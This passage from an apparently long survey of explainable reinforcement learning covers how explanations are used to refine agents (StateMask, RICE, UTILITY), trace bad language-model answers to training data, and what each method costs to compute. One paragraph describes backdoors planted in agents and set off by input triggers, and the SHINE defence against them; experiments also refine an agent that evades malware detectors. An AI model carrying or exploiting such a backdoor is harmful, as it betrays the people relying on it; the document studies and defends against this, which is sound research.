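In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues replace the table with further training. They find the most important run of steps in an episode, replay the episode up to the start of that run, and train the agent from there to the end of the game. The agent's network can then apply what it learns to similar states, whereas the table only covers near-exact matches.

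The agent's win rate rose by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Steps chosen by EDGE, the lazy gap or Value-max led to smaller gains in all four games. These results again include no comparison with randomly chosen steps.

Training only from critical steps can also make an agent worse at the rest of the task. Cheng and colleagues found this in *RICE* with an agent used to test malware detectors, which alters malicious programs until a detector no longer recognises them. Before refinement, the agent evaded the detector in 33.8% of attempts. After training only from critical steps, it succeeded in 50.8% of attempts that started from those steps, but in only 36.2% of attempts that started from the beginning, compared with 38.8% after ordinary further training.

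### Mixing critical and ordinary starts

RICE addresses this problem by starting some training episodes at critical steps and the rest at the usual beginning. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, because an agent that keeps repeating its old actions may not find better ones. Cheng and colleagues use the mask network to choose the critical steps, and then repeat the following procedure:

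1. With probability $p$, run the trained agent for an episode, find the step with the highest importance score and reset the simulator to it. Otherwise, start the episode in the usual way.
2. Let the agent play from there, and add an exploration bonus to the reward for each action.
3. Update the agent's policy with PPO.
4. Update the network that calculates the bonus, so that states become less rewarding as they become familiar.

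The bonus comes from a method called random network distillation. It uses a network $f$ with fixed random weights and a second network $\hat f$, which learns to predict the output of the first. The second network predicts well in states like those it has trained on and badly in new ones. The agent's reward becomes

$$R'_t = R_t + \lambda\,\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. In the environment with the key, this could encourage the lamp-reading agent to try pushing the door in the dark, because the result would be unfamiliar.

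After refinement with mixed starting states but no exploration bonus, the agent that alters malicious programs evaded the detector in 58.4% of attempts from the usual start. Adding the bonus raised this to 68.2%. The agent's behaviour also became more varied, whereas before refinement it had made the same kind of alteration almost every time.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests of RICE on eight tasks, setting $p$ to 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best. Performance was lower when all episodes started normally or all started at critical steps. Having an exploration bonus mattered more than its exact size.

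### What the bound means

Cheng and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the refined agent can fall short of the best possible policy. Written with the constant that their final version leaves out, it is

$$V^{*} - V' \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\beta}\;\max_s \frac{d^{*}(s)}{d_{\text{crit}}(s)}$$

$V^{*}$ is the best policy's expected return from the usual starting states, and $V'$ is the refined policy's. $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on how much the refined agent could still gain, on average, by improving a single action in the states it meets during training. $\beta$ is the share of episodes that start at critical steps. $d^{*}(s)$ is the discounted share of time the best policy spends in state $s$, and $d_{\text{crit}}(s)$ is the share of critical starts that begin there.

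The ratio appears because an agent can do well in the states where it trains but badly in those the best policy would visit. Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that accounts for only 1% of the critical starts. The ratio for that state is 10. If the state accounted for 5% of the starts, the ratio would be 2, and doing badly there would raise $\epsilon$ more.

This inequality holds however the starting states are chosen, including at random. To argue that the mask network makes the limit tighter, Cheng and colleagues treat choosing important states as equivalent to sampling the states visited by a better policy. They then assume that a better policy always covers the best policy's states at least as well as a worse one does, which they check only in an environment with two states.

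The environment with the key is a counterexample to the claim that the mask network tightens the limit. Step 2 is never critical, so the critical starts exclude it, although the best policy passes through it. The ratio's denominator is then zero, so the inequality sets no limit. Randomly chosen steps would include step 2 and give a finite limit.

The inequality also does not explain why mixing helps, so the case for RICE depends on its experiments. For a given $\epsilon$, the limit is lowest when $\beta$ is 1, meaning that every episode starts at a critical step, but this worked badly in the experiments.

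### What the explanation adds to extra training

A refined agent has had more training than the original, so it might have improved without any explanation. Cheng and colleagues control for this in two ways. They continue training with PPO from the usual starting states, and they run RICE with randomly chosen steps instead of the steps the mask network selects. The second control keeps the restarts and the exploration bonus but removes the explanation.

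The experiments covered four simulated robots and four applications. In selfish mining, an agent withholds new blocks from a cryptocurrency's public record to earn more than its share. In network defence, the agent protects computers from an attacker. The other two applications are driving through traffic and altering malicious programs, for which the table gives the percentage of successful attempts. Higher numbers are better in every row.

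| Task | Before refinement | Ordinary further training | Critical steps only | RICE, random steps | RICE, mask-chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559 | 3639 | 3652 | 3649 | 3664 |
| Walker2d | 3769 | 3966 | 3967 | 3970 | 3983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2024 | 2133 | 2085 | 2132 | 2139 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
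| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Altering malicious programs | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The explanation adds little in the simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, RICE with random steps achieves about 86% of the gain it achieves with the explanation. The remaining difference of 15 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. In the other three tasks, random steps give between 86% and 94% of the gain. Ordinary further training does about as well as RICE with random steps in Reacher and HalfCheetah.

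The choice of steps matters much more in the applications. In driving, random steps give only 21% of RICE's gain, and the two results differ by 5.31, about three times the standard deviation of either. In selfish mining, random steps give 33% of the gain. In network defence, they make the agent worse than it was before refinement, while steps chosen by the mask improve it. For malicious programs, random steps give 42% of the gain, but the two results differ by only about one standard deviation.

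However, comparing RICE with the random control can overstate the explanation's value to a developer. In driving, RICE with random steps does worse than ordinary further training, so the most useful comparison is between RICE's 17.03 and the 13.37 that ordinary further training reaches without an explanation. The difference of 3.66 is a little over half of RICE's total gain. The random control instead tests whether the restarts work because of where they begin.

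The driving results also suggest that restarting is risky unless the steps are well chosen and training includes enough ordinary starts. Restarting only at critical steps lowered the return from 10.30 to 7.62, even though the mask network had chosen those steps. That procedure also lacked the exploration bonus, so we cannot tell from the table alone how much of the drop came from the missing ordinary starts.

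The difference between robots and applications may arise because a walking robot repeats similar movements throughout an episode, so many steps give it similar practice, while a few moments in traffic can decide whether a car reaches its destination. But Cheng and colleagues report that steps chosen by the mask worked better than random ones for robots too, in versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah that reward the robot only after it has moved a certain distance. An informed choice of steps may help more when ordinary training gives the agent little reward to learn from.

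Cheng and colleagues also tried choosing the steps with integrated gradients and AIRS on the four robot tasks. Both did slightly better than random steps in every task, and the mask network did slightly better than both. In Hopper, random steps scored 3649, integrated gradients 3653, AIRS 3654 and the mask network 3664. Such small differences are weak evidence that one explanation is better than another. The original StateMask network did almost as well as RICE's simpler one in every task.

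### Critical steps are not always mistakes

The agent may already handle a critical step perfectly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that restarting from such a step teaches the agent little, and suggest filtering out states where the policy has already settled on the best action.

The opposite problem may be more serious. RICE's mask network marks a step as unimportant if a random action would do better than the agent's own, so it can overlook the very mistakes that need repair. This happens to the lamp-reading agent when it stands still in the dark:

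| Situation | Agent's action | Mask network | Return lost compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Takes the key | Keeps the action | 0 |
| Step 2 | Either action | Replaces it | 0 |
| Step 3, lit lamp | Pushes the door | Keeps the action | 0 |
| Step 3, dark lamp, holding the key | Stands still | Replaces it | 1 |

An ideally trained mask network would therefore never direct RICE to the situation that needs repair. In an episode with a broken lamp, the most important step would be step 1, where ordinary training starts anyway. The exploration bonus might still lead the agent to learn to push in the dark, but the explanation would not have helped.

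The mask network does find some mistakes. In one driving episode that ended in a collision, it marked the moment when the car cut across two lanes into the path of another vehicle. After refinement, the car took another route and reached its destination. A random action at that moment might have been no safer than the agent's own, in which case replacing the agent's action would have had no apparent benefit for the mask network.

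### Looking for mistakes directly

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, look for the agent's mistakes instead of its most important steps. They score the agent's action $a$ in state $s$ by how much worse it is than the best available action:

$$l(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a') - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

They call this the misleading level. It is the last column of the table above, where only the lamp-reading agent's mistake in the dark has a nonzero score. The values of actions that the agent rarely takes are hard to estimate. Liu and Zhu assume that they can see only the agent's recorded behaviour, so they fit a policy that imitates the agent and collect more data from the environment to estimate that policy's action-values.

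The highest-scoring state-action pairs are the lower of two levels of explanation. For the higher level, Liu and Zhu use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that an agent's behaviour would maximise. If the task rewards a drone for reaching a goal but the drone flies elsewhere, the learned reward $\hat r$ will be high along the drone's route. Comparing $\hat r$ with the true reward $r$ shows where the drone behaves as if it had a different goal.

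Each level changes the agent's training in a different way. The comparison between rewards produces a new reward for training:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \theta(s,a)\,\big(r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big)$$

The function $\theta$ determines how strongly to correct the reward for each state and action. If the true reward is 1, the learned reward is 0.2 and $\theta$ is 0.5, the agent receives 1.4. This correction is called reward shaping. The list of mistakes becomes a constraint. Each action on the list has a cost, and the agent's expected total cost must stay below a budget $b$.

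Training has to find both a good correction and a good policy, so Liu and Zhu set it up as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \{J_{r_\theta}(\pi) + H(\pi)\} \;\text{ subject to }\; J_c(\pi) \le b$$

$J_r$ is the expected return under the true reward, $J_{r_\theta}$ the return under the corrected reward and $J_c$ the total cost. $H$ encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. The inner problem trains a policy with the corrected reward and the constraint. The outer problem adjusts $\theta$ according to how well that policy does on the true reward, so a correction that raises only the corrected return has no advantage.

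In the experiments, simulated robots received their rewards only once every 20 steps. Liu and Zhu trained each agent until it stopped improving and then compared their complete method with versions that used only one level of explanation:

| Task | Original agent | Constraint only | RICE | Shaping only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 383 | 422 | 456 | 696 | 716 |
| Hopper | 193 | 210 | 233 | 289 | 318 |
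| Walker2d | 135 | 176 | 177 | 211 | 243 |
| Ant | 68 | 75 | 77 | 88 | 106 |

Using both the constraint and reward shaping works best, but reward shaping alone gives 53% to 94% of the full improvement, while the constraint alone gives 12% to 38%. The constraint alone does slightly worse than RICE in all four tasks according to Liu and Zhu's own figures, although they write that it beats RICE. Avoiding a few known mistakes seems to help less than changing the reward everywhere.

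The shaped reward may also help regardless of the quality of the explanation, because it gives the agent feedback at every step, whereas the true reward arrives only every 20 steps. Another method that learns additional rewards, but does not compare $r$ with $\hat r$, improved the agents less than shaping alone did. This is some evidence that the comparison is useful, although the two methods differ in other ways. Liu and Zhu also report that training worked much better with this form of correction than with an unrestricted learned reward.

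Some papers treat an agent's improvement as evidence that the explanation is faithful. RICE's random control shows why improvement alone is a weak test. In Hopper, an agent that trains from randomly chosen steps, which explain nothing, improves nearly as much as one that trains from steps chosen by the mask. Improvement is meaningful evidence of fidelity only if the explanation improves the agent more than an uninformative substitute does.

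### Corrections by people

A critical step shows where to look for a better action, but not what that action is. People can sometimes provide it, as in Van Waveren and colleagues' work on human corrections. *RICE* describes similar work by Guan and colleagues (2021) and adds that people can mark actions the agent must avoid.

This could work well for the lamp-reading agent, because anyone who sees it standing in front of the door with the key could tell it to push. Giving advice is harder when an agent has many actions or controls several joints at once. People also have to find the decisive steps and turn their advice into rules, which takes time. A ranking of steps could shorten the search, as long as it included the mistake.

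Sometimes the fault is in the agent's reward rather than the agent itself. Cheng and colleagues found such a fault while examining the agent that alters malicious programs. The agent often repeated one alteration several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask network assigned high importance only to the first, so the researchers inspected the reward function.

The function compared the detector's current score with its score at the start of the episode, instead of its score one step earlier. If the first alteration lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and two repetitions left it there, the agent would receive 0.2 three times, although only the first alteration had any effect. Rewarding the drop at each step would give 0.2, 0 and 0.

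Cheng and colleagues made the reward depend only on the states before and after each action, and tripled the intermediate rewards. A new agent trained with this reward evaded the detector in 72.0% of attempts, compared with 42.2% under the old, faulty reward and 57.5% after RICE refined an agent with that faulty reward. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the result shows that an explanation can be most valuable when a developer uses it to question the training setup, which RICE's automatic procedure does not change.

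### Changing what the agent sees

Some repairs require identifying both a time step and a part of the input. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues studied a runner whose opponent had learned to fall in a way that made the runner fall too. EDGE gave these moments the highest importance in games the runner lost, but not in games it won.

Guo and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE had marked, which raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points. Doing the same at steps chosen by the other explanation methods raised it by 8.5 to 25.4 points. The 35.3-point gain is far larger than any from the table of corrected actions, probably because the losses had one common cause that a simple change could remove. EDGE provided only the steps, and the researchers worked out from the recordings which part of the input to hide.

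SHINE uses step-level explanations and feature attributions to neutralise backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker plants in an agent and can later set off by putting a trigger in its input. The step-level explanation can narrow down when the trigger acts, and the attribution can narrow down where it is in the input. Knowing an agent's critical steps can also help an attacker.

Attribution and causal explanations can suggest similar repairs even without a ranking of steps. If Shapley values show that an agent relies on the lamp, a developer could hide the lamp and retrain the agent to use the key. Kekić and colleagues found that more negative torque would help one of their pendulum policies, so a developer could try shifting that policy's actions in that direction. In both cases, the developer would have to compare any improvement with the effect of ordinary further training.

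### Tracing bad answers to training data

An explanation can also help find the training data that led to a mistake. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. If some of those choices were misleading, the reward model may give a bad answer a high score, and the language model may learn to produce it.

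Liu, Xu and colleagues explain a bad answer by finding the training comparisons that could account for its high score. They represent the answer as a list of features $\phi(\bar x, \bar y)$, where $\bar x$ is the prompt and $\bar y$ the answer. They then look for nearby comparisons that can be combined to reproduce those features:

$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - \phi(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

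Here $y_i^{+}$ is the answer people preferred and $y_i^{-}$ is the one they rejected. The weights $\omega_i$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If no combination reproduces the features exactly, the method uses the closest one the training data allows. It adds comparisons one at a time, starting with the nearest, until a suitable combination exists.

The repair has two stages. First, it partly reverses the reward model's training on these comparisons, so that they affect its scores less. It then trains the language model with the changed reward model, but only on prompts that had received bad answers. On the other prompts, a penalty keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. Removing the comparisons and retraining from scratch would take more computation and could lose information useful elsewhere.

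In one experiment, researchers used 500 prompts to find bad answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, then repaired the model. On new prompts, they compared its answers before and after the repair with those of an earlier version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A separate reward model preferred the model's answers to the earlier version's 68.3% of the time before the repair and 76.4% after it. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the figure rose from 68.0% to 78.5%.

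The agreement between the two judges matters because the first had also helped select the bad answers for repair. But these figures compare the repaired model with one that had no further training, so they do not separate the effect of finding the right comparisons from the effect of extra training on difficult prompts. A control that reversed the training on randomly chosen comparisons would help separate these effects, as random steps did for RICE.

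Explanations can also guide an agent while it is still learning. In *Explain to Gain*, Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this use, and build measurements from explanations into training. *ERCI* (2025) combines causal inference with experience replay, a technique in which an agent learns repeatedly from stored steps. These methods don't start with a finished agent to repair, so the natural comparison is with an agent given the same amount of training without the explanations.

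## What each kind of explanation costs to compute

Cheng and colleagues spent almost 25 hours training the mask network that chose critical steps for RICE's driving agent. Developers train this network once for each agent. TabularSHAP, which calculates Shapley values from a tree surrogate, can explain an action in 3 milliseconds and repeats the calculation for every explanation. Some methods also need the agent to act in its environment, which takes longer if the environment runs slowly and is risky if mistakes there can do harm.

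If a method takes $F$ seconds to fit and $u$ seconds for each explanation, $N$ explanations take

$$T(N) = F + N u$$

Suppose that one method takes two hours to fit and then explains almost instantly, while another needs no fitting but takes 10 seconds per explanation. Two hours are 7,200 seconds, so the methods take the same total time at about 720 explanations. The second method is faster for an engineer who wants to explain a single crash, while the first is faster for an auditor who wants to explain every decision in a 1,000-step episode.

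The calculation makes sense only for methods used to answer the same question. A mask network and a Shapley value are not substitutes, however much compute each takes. $N$ includes only the explanations made before the explainer has to be refitted, for instance because the agent has changed.

Environment steps are best counted separately from computing time, because a faster computer does not speed up a real robot or make its collisions less harmful. In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that forcing random actions may be infeasible where safety is critical, but note that developers of such agents typically have to build a simulator for training anyway. RICE also needs to reset the simulator to a chosen state. Where that is impossible, Cheng and colleagues suggest training an agent to reach the state through a series of intermediate goals, which adds to the training required.

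### Attribution

The number of subsets in an exact Shapley calculation doubles with each added feature. Lunar Lander has 8 features and therefore 256 subsets. If the method averages over 100 reference states for each subset, it needs 25,600 evaluations of the policy, which is feasible for a small network. Dunk City Dynasty, an online basketball game in *XRL-Bench*, has 520 features and about $3 \times 10^{156}$ subsets. For inputs this large, every practical method samples or approximates.

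One sampling method reveals the features in random orders. Each order takes $n + 1$ evaluations for $n$ features, so 1,000 orders for the basketball agent, which has 520 features, take 521,000 evaluations. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

TabularSHAP instead approximates the agent with its tree surrogate. An algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate their exact Shapley values without evaluating all the subsets.

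*XRL-Bench* timed seven attribution methods on a PC with a 16-core Intel Core i9 processor. In Lunar Lander, all seven took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. In Dunk City Dynasty, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while GradientSHAP and LIME averaged around 10 seconds. At these speeds, explaining all 18,889 steps in the benchmark's recording of that game would take TabularSHAP about a minute and the two slower methods about 52 hours each.

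The 0.003 seconds may leave out the time it takes to fit the trees. Even if fitting took ten minutes, TabularSHAP would take less total time in this game than a method that needs 10 seconds per explanation after about 60 explanations. In Lunar Lander, where every method takes less than 0.15 seconds, it would take at least 4,000 explanations to make up the same ten minutes.

Methods that alter an image one region at a time are slow, because each altered frame needs its own pass through the network. DeepSHAP instead passes contributions backwards through the network. It was the fastest of the five methods the benchmark tested on Breakout, at 0.234 seconds per frame, or about four minutes for 1,000 frames.

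A slower method does not necessarily produce a more faithful explanation. In Dunk City Dynasty, GradientSHAP took over 3,000 times as long as TabularSHAP and did worse on all four of the benchmark's fidelity metrics. LIME was about as slow as GradientSHAP, but it beat TabularSHAP on both metrics that add noise to the features. The benchmark ran every method with its default settings, and a sampling method can always run faster by taking fewer samples, so the timings do not show how long each method would take to reach the same accuracy.

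A developer may need to weigh the computation an explanation takes against the work of debugging without one. The benchmark's developers work at the games company NetEase, where engineers usually guess why a bot misbehaves, run an experiment and adjust the bot, often many times. Each round takes a long time because training is slow. In the action game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, bots attacked twice before using a skill that expert players use after one attack. Shapley values for the second attack pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable.

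The engineers then found a bug in the game's programming interface, which failed to register that a bot was still on the ground after attacking. Once they fixed it, the bots learned the expert combination. The engineers do not report how much time this saved, but avoiding one unnecessary training run could easily save more time than it takes to compute several thousand explanations at 0.003 seconds each.

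### Step importance

Mask networks take a lot of computation to fit because they learn by trial and error, as the agent did. Cheng and colleagues trained StateMask's network and RICE's simpler version on the same number of samples in each of eight tasks, using a server with eight A100 graphics processors. The last column shows the training time per sample for RICE's version.

| Task | Samples | StateMask, minutes | RICE's version, minutes | Milliseconds per sample |
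|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 300,000 | 257 | 207 | 41 |
| Walker2d | 300,000 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Reacher | 300,000 | 143 | 117 | 23 |
| HalfCheetah | 300,000 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Selfish mining | 1,500,000 | 159 | 139 | 6 |
| Network defence | 10,000,000 | 1,323 | 1,090 | 7 |
| Driving | 2,443,260 | 1,830 | 1,479 | 36 |
| Altering malicious programs | 32,349 | 846 | 689 | 1,278 |

RICE's version saves time in every task by skipping StateMask's estimates of returns. Cheng and colleagues report an average saving of 16.8%, though the times in the table give an average closer to 17.1%. The saving is useful but too small to change the scale of the computation, since the driving task still takes about a day.

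The number of samples does not reliably predict the computing time. Altering malicious programs needs the fewest samples but takes over 11 hours, probably because each step has to modify a program and run the detector on it. Hopper takes more than nine times as long as HalfCheetah with the same number of samples, although both are simple simulated robots. This suggests that the times also depend on details of the software or on how busy the server was.

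Across its ten games, *StateMask* used from 800 training steps in Cart Pole to 80 million in StarCraft II. Before training, Cheng and colleagues ran each agent for 500 episodes to estimate its return. A Cart Pole episode can last 500 steps, so this preparation could take 250,000 steps, over 300 times as many as the training if both figures count environment steps. For an easy task, most of the computation may therefore come before training starts.

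A trained mask network scores a step in a single pass. In the four games where Cheng and colleagues timed explanations, StateMask took about as long per episode as Value-max, which only reads the agent's value estimate. The lazy gap took much longer because it also requires approximating action-values.

Cheng and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the efficiency of EDGE, which predicts returns from recorded episodes. In their paper, they object that EDGE must build a separate model for each new trajectory, which limits its efficiency. In their supplement, they describe it as a global method whose explanation time is negligible. Both statements could be true if reading EDGE's fitted weights takes almost no time for episodes it has already processed, but a new episode requires another fit. EDGE would then be fast for studying a fixed set of recordings but slow for explaining new episodes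 as they arrive.

Checking the explanations also takes environment steps. For the fidelity test, Cheng and colleagues used 500 episodes, four sizes for the set of top-ranked steps and three repetitions, or 6,000 partly randomised replays for each method in each game.

Using the explanations to refine the agent takes more computation. RICE runs the trained agent for a whole episode before each training episode that starts at a critical step. If half of the training episodes start this way, this adds one extra episode for every two training episodes. To compare RICE with ordinary further training using equal computation, researchers would have to give the ordinary agent these extra steps and those used to train the mask network.

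The total can still be small compared with training an agent from scratch. Cheng and colleagues give the example of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent that took over a month to train on specialised chips. Retraining an agent that strong could cost millions of dollars.

However, the computation spent on a mask network may be wasted if the agent has learned almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues show this with Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. After a million training steps, their agent still often got stuck near its starting point. The critical steps in its episodes were of no use to RICE, which became equivalent to training with an exploration bonus alone.

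### Causal graphs

The computation needed to learn a causal graph depends on the number of variables $n$. Zhang and colleagues compare CausalXRL with methods that rely on independence tests. In the worst case, the number of tests grows as $O(n^{k+2})$, where $k$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the true graph. They give CausalXRL's complexity as $O(n^2)$, because it considers every ordered pair of variables once.

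With 14 variables and $k = 3$, the first formula gives $14^5 = 537{,}824$ independence tests and the second gives $14^2 = 196$ fits of CausalXRL's regression trees (BART). These counts are not directly comparable because a single fit can take much longer than a single test. Fitting gets slower as the number of variables or records grows.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how long each method took to build a global graph, averaged over five runs. They used PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests. FCI allows for unrecorded common causes.

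| Environment | Variables | PC, seconds | FCI, seconds | CausalXRL, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL was clearly the fastest in all four environments, but the measurements do not show its advantage continuing to grow with the number of variables, as the formulas suggest it should. Between 4 and 14 variables, PC's time increased by a factor of about 12.3, almost exactly in proportion to $n^2$. PC and FCI both took less time with 14 variables than with 12. Their worst case depends on how densely the variables are connected, so a larger but sparser graph can take less time.

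CausalXRL's times are also surprisingly short. With 14 variables, there are 182 ordered pairs of different variables, so half a second leaves less than 3 milliseconds for each BART fit. That is very little time for a method that normally samples many versions of its trees. The software may run fits in parallel, or the timing may leave out part of the work.

The algorithm could also use fewer fits. It predicts the change in each variable from the present values of all the others, regardless of which one it is testing as the cause. One fit per outcome would therefore be enough, reducing the total from 182 to 14, unless the method also models what determines each cause.

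None of the timed cases has more than 14 variables. Zhang and colleagues expect CausalXRL to handle dozens, but say that learning and displaying a graph with hundreds both remain challenging. A set of 100 variables has 9,900 ordered pairs, and even if the computer could process them quickly, few people could read the resulting graph.

The local graph for a single recorded step should take little computation, because it reuses the fitted models and needs only new predictions. Defining the variables may take longer than the computation, and could easily do so for a game like MicroRTS. Zhang and colleagues' procedure requires experts to propose and debate the variables, and to label unseen states or clips to check that the software calculates each variable as they intended. The running times do not include these hours.

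### Responsibility and alternative futures

MeanRESP, which scores how responsible each feature is for an action, does not require training an explainer, but each explanation can take a great deal of computation. An exact calculation covers every witness set of other features and every combination of values for that set. With ten features that can each take five values, it may have to query the policy in $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, states. An exact Shapley calculation for the same ten features covers only 1,024 subsets, although each subset requires an average over reference states.

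The amount of computation each query needs also depends on the type of cause. To test whether a feature of the state caused an action, the method can pass an altered state to the existing policy. If the agent plans with an explicit model and the possible cause is a reward, the method has to recompute the best policy for each alternative reward.

Nashed and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on running time for exact and approximate methods, as well as results on sampling error. They write that exact analysis of planning under uncertainty often takes too much computation to be practical, whatever the framework, and describe three alternatives. The first is to approximate the exact calculation, as the sampled version of MeanRESP does. The second is to use heuristics, which take little computation and are easy to implement but typically cover only one part of the agent's decision model, such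 as its rewards. The third is to simplify the problem or the policy and explain the simpler version, though the explanation can then leave out whatever the simplification removed.

Sampling saves time but can miss causes with low responsibility, so a quick explanation tends to include mostly simple causes. If only one sample in 100 would reveal a cause, it takes about 300 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. The scores are also less precise with few samples, so two causes with similar responsibility can be ranked in the wrong order.

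Methods that compare possible futures use most of their computation to simulate steps. Gozlan and Goldman's tree for the traffic-light agent, with four possible actions and a depth of three decisions, simulated at most $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$ decisions. Looking six decisions ahead could take 5,460, and simulating each action several times to reduce the effect of chance would multiply that number.

### The costs side by side

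The times below show roughly how long each method takes, but they can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different machines and tasks. The counts of environment steps exclude those needed to test an explanation or refine the agent.

| Kind of explanation | Fitting once | Each explanation | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | None for most methods; no figure found for TabularSHAP | Under 0.15 seconds with 8 features; from 0.003 to about 10 seconds with 520 | 18,889 to 219,392 recorded steps in the benchmark's four games without images |
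| Step importance, with RICE's mask network | 22 minutes to 25 hours | One network pass per step; no figure found in seconds | 32,349 to 10 million samples |
| Causal graph, with CausalXRL | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for 4 to 14 variables; no figure found for experts' time | No figure found | 200 recorded episodes |
| Causal responsibility, with MeanRESP on a trained network | None | Grows exponentially with the number of features if exact | None |

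## Whether explanations hold for new states, policies and environments

A mask network that took a day to train is worth keeping only while its scores stay correct. The scores can become wrong when the agent reaches states that the explainer never encountered, when developers retrain the agent, or when the environment changes. Whether a method works for another kind of agent, such as a team of robots or a language model, is a separate question, because the method only has to produce a faithful new explanation, not reuse an old one.

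Papers tend to use the same words for whether a method works in new settings and whether a particular explanation still holds in them. In *StateMask*, for example, Cheng and colleagues call their method generalisable because it also works in turn-based games. That doesn't imply that a particular explanation stays true when the state, policy or environment changes.

### A lamp that never lights

In the second version of the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, the lamp may be broken. If it always is, the lamp-reading agent still takes the key but sees no light and stands still, so it earns 0 in every episode.

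The agent's policy is the same as before, so the attribution to the lamp still holds if the old reference states are used. With independent draws from those states, the Shapley values for standing still are 0.5 for the lamp and 0 for the key. In new reference states the lamp would always be dark, so both values would be 0.

The important steps change. A random action at step 1 used to lower the expected return by 0.5, but now it makes no difference because the agent stands still with or without the key. Only step 3 matters now. A random action there pushes the door half the time, which raises the expected return from 0 to 0.5.

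A mask network trained in the first version could mark the wrong step as important. At step 1 it receives the same input as before, so it would still mark that step as important. At step 3, its training included a dark lamp only when a random action had left the key on the floor and nothing the agent did could earn the reward. If the network's output depends on the lamp, it will mark step 3 as unimportant.

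The learned arrow from the key to the lamp is now false, so any explanation built on it is wrong too. If we compute causal Shapley values with the old graph, we assume that holding the key lights the lamp. For standing still, we then get 0.75 for the lamp and −0.25 for the key. The negative value implies that the key counted against standing still, but the key no longer has any effect on what this agent does.

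Retraining the agent has a different effect. Suppose that developers keep the working lamp but train the agent to read the key instead:

| Explanation | Original agent, working lamp | Retrained agent, working lamp | Original agent, lamp always dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values at step 3 (key, lamp) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Change in return from a random action at steps 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, +0.5 |
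| Arrow from the key to the lamp | True | True | False |
| Arrow from the lamp to the push | True | False | True |

The attribution depends on the policy, the arrow from the key to the lamp depends on the environment, and step importance depends on both. Step importance still holds after the retraining here only because the two agents behave identically while the lamp works.

### States outside the recording

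EDGE, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier all learn from recorded episodes. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues write that the fidelity of these methods depends heavily on the quality of the recordings, which limits how well the methods can measure the importance of unseen states. The survey shares some authors with StateMask, a competing method, and offers no experiment to support this claim, but the reasoning is sound. If a lamp breaks once in a thousand episodes and developers record 500, there is a 61% chance that the recording contains no broken lamp. A model fitted to that recording would still score a step with a dark lamp and a key in hand, but it would have no examples of a broken lamp to base the score on.

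A mask network encounters a wider range of states, because the random actions during its training push the agent off its usual path. It is hard to tell how much wider from the published fidelity scores, because Cheng and colleagues calculated them on episodes that the same agent played in the same game, so most of the states were probably familiar.

Attribution methods that query the agent directly have less trouble with new states because they compute a new explanation for each one. TabularSHAP has more trouble because it relies on trees that imitate the agent, and these can imitate it poorly in states their training data did not cover.

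Zhang and colleagues intend CausalXRL's graphs to be faithful to the policy's behaviour only over the trajectories they collected. Using such a graph to predict play on an unfamiliar map goes beyond what they claim.

### An agent that has seen too little

Sometimes the agent's own experience is too narrow, and then more recordings of it do not help. RICE, which restarts training from critical steps, relies on an assumption about this:

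$$\max_s \frac{d^{*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)} \le C$$

Here $d^{*}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the trained agent's share, and $C$ is a finite constant. The agent must visit every state that the best policy visits, but it need not act well there. The lamp-reading agent meets this condition even when some lamps are broken, because it still reaches the door with the key in the dark and fails only by then standing still.

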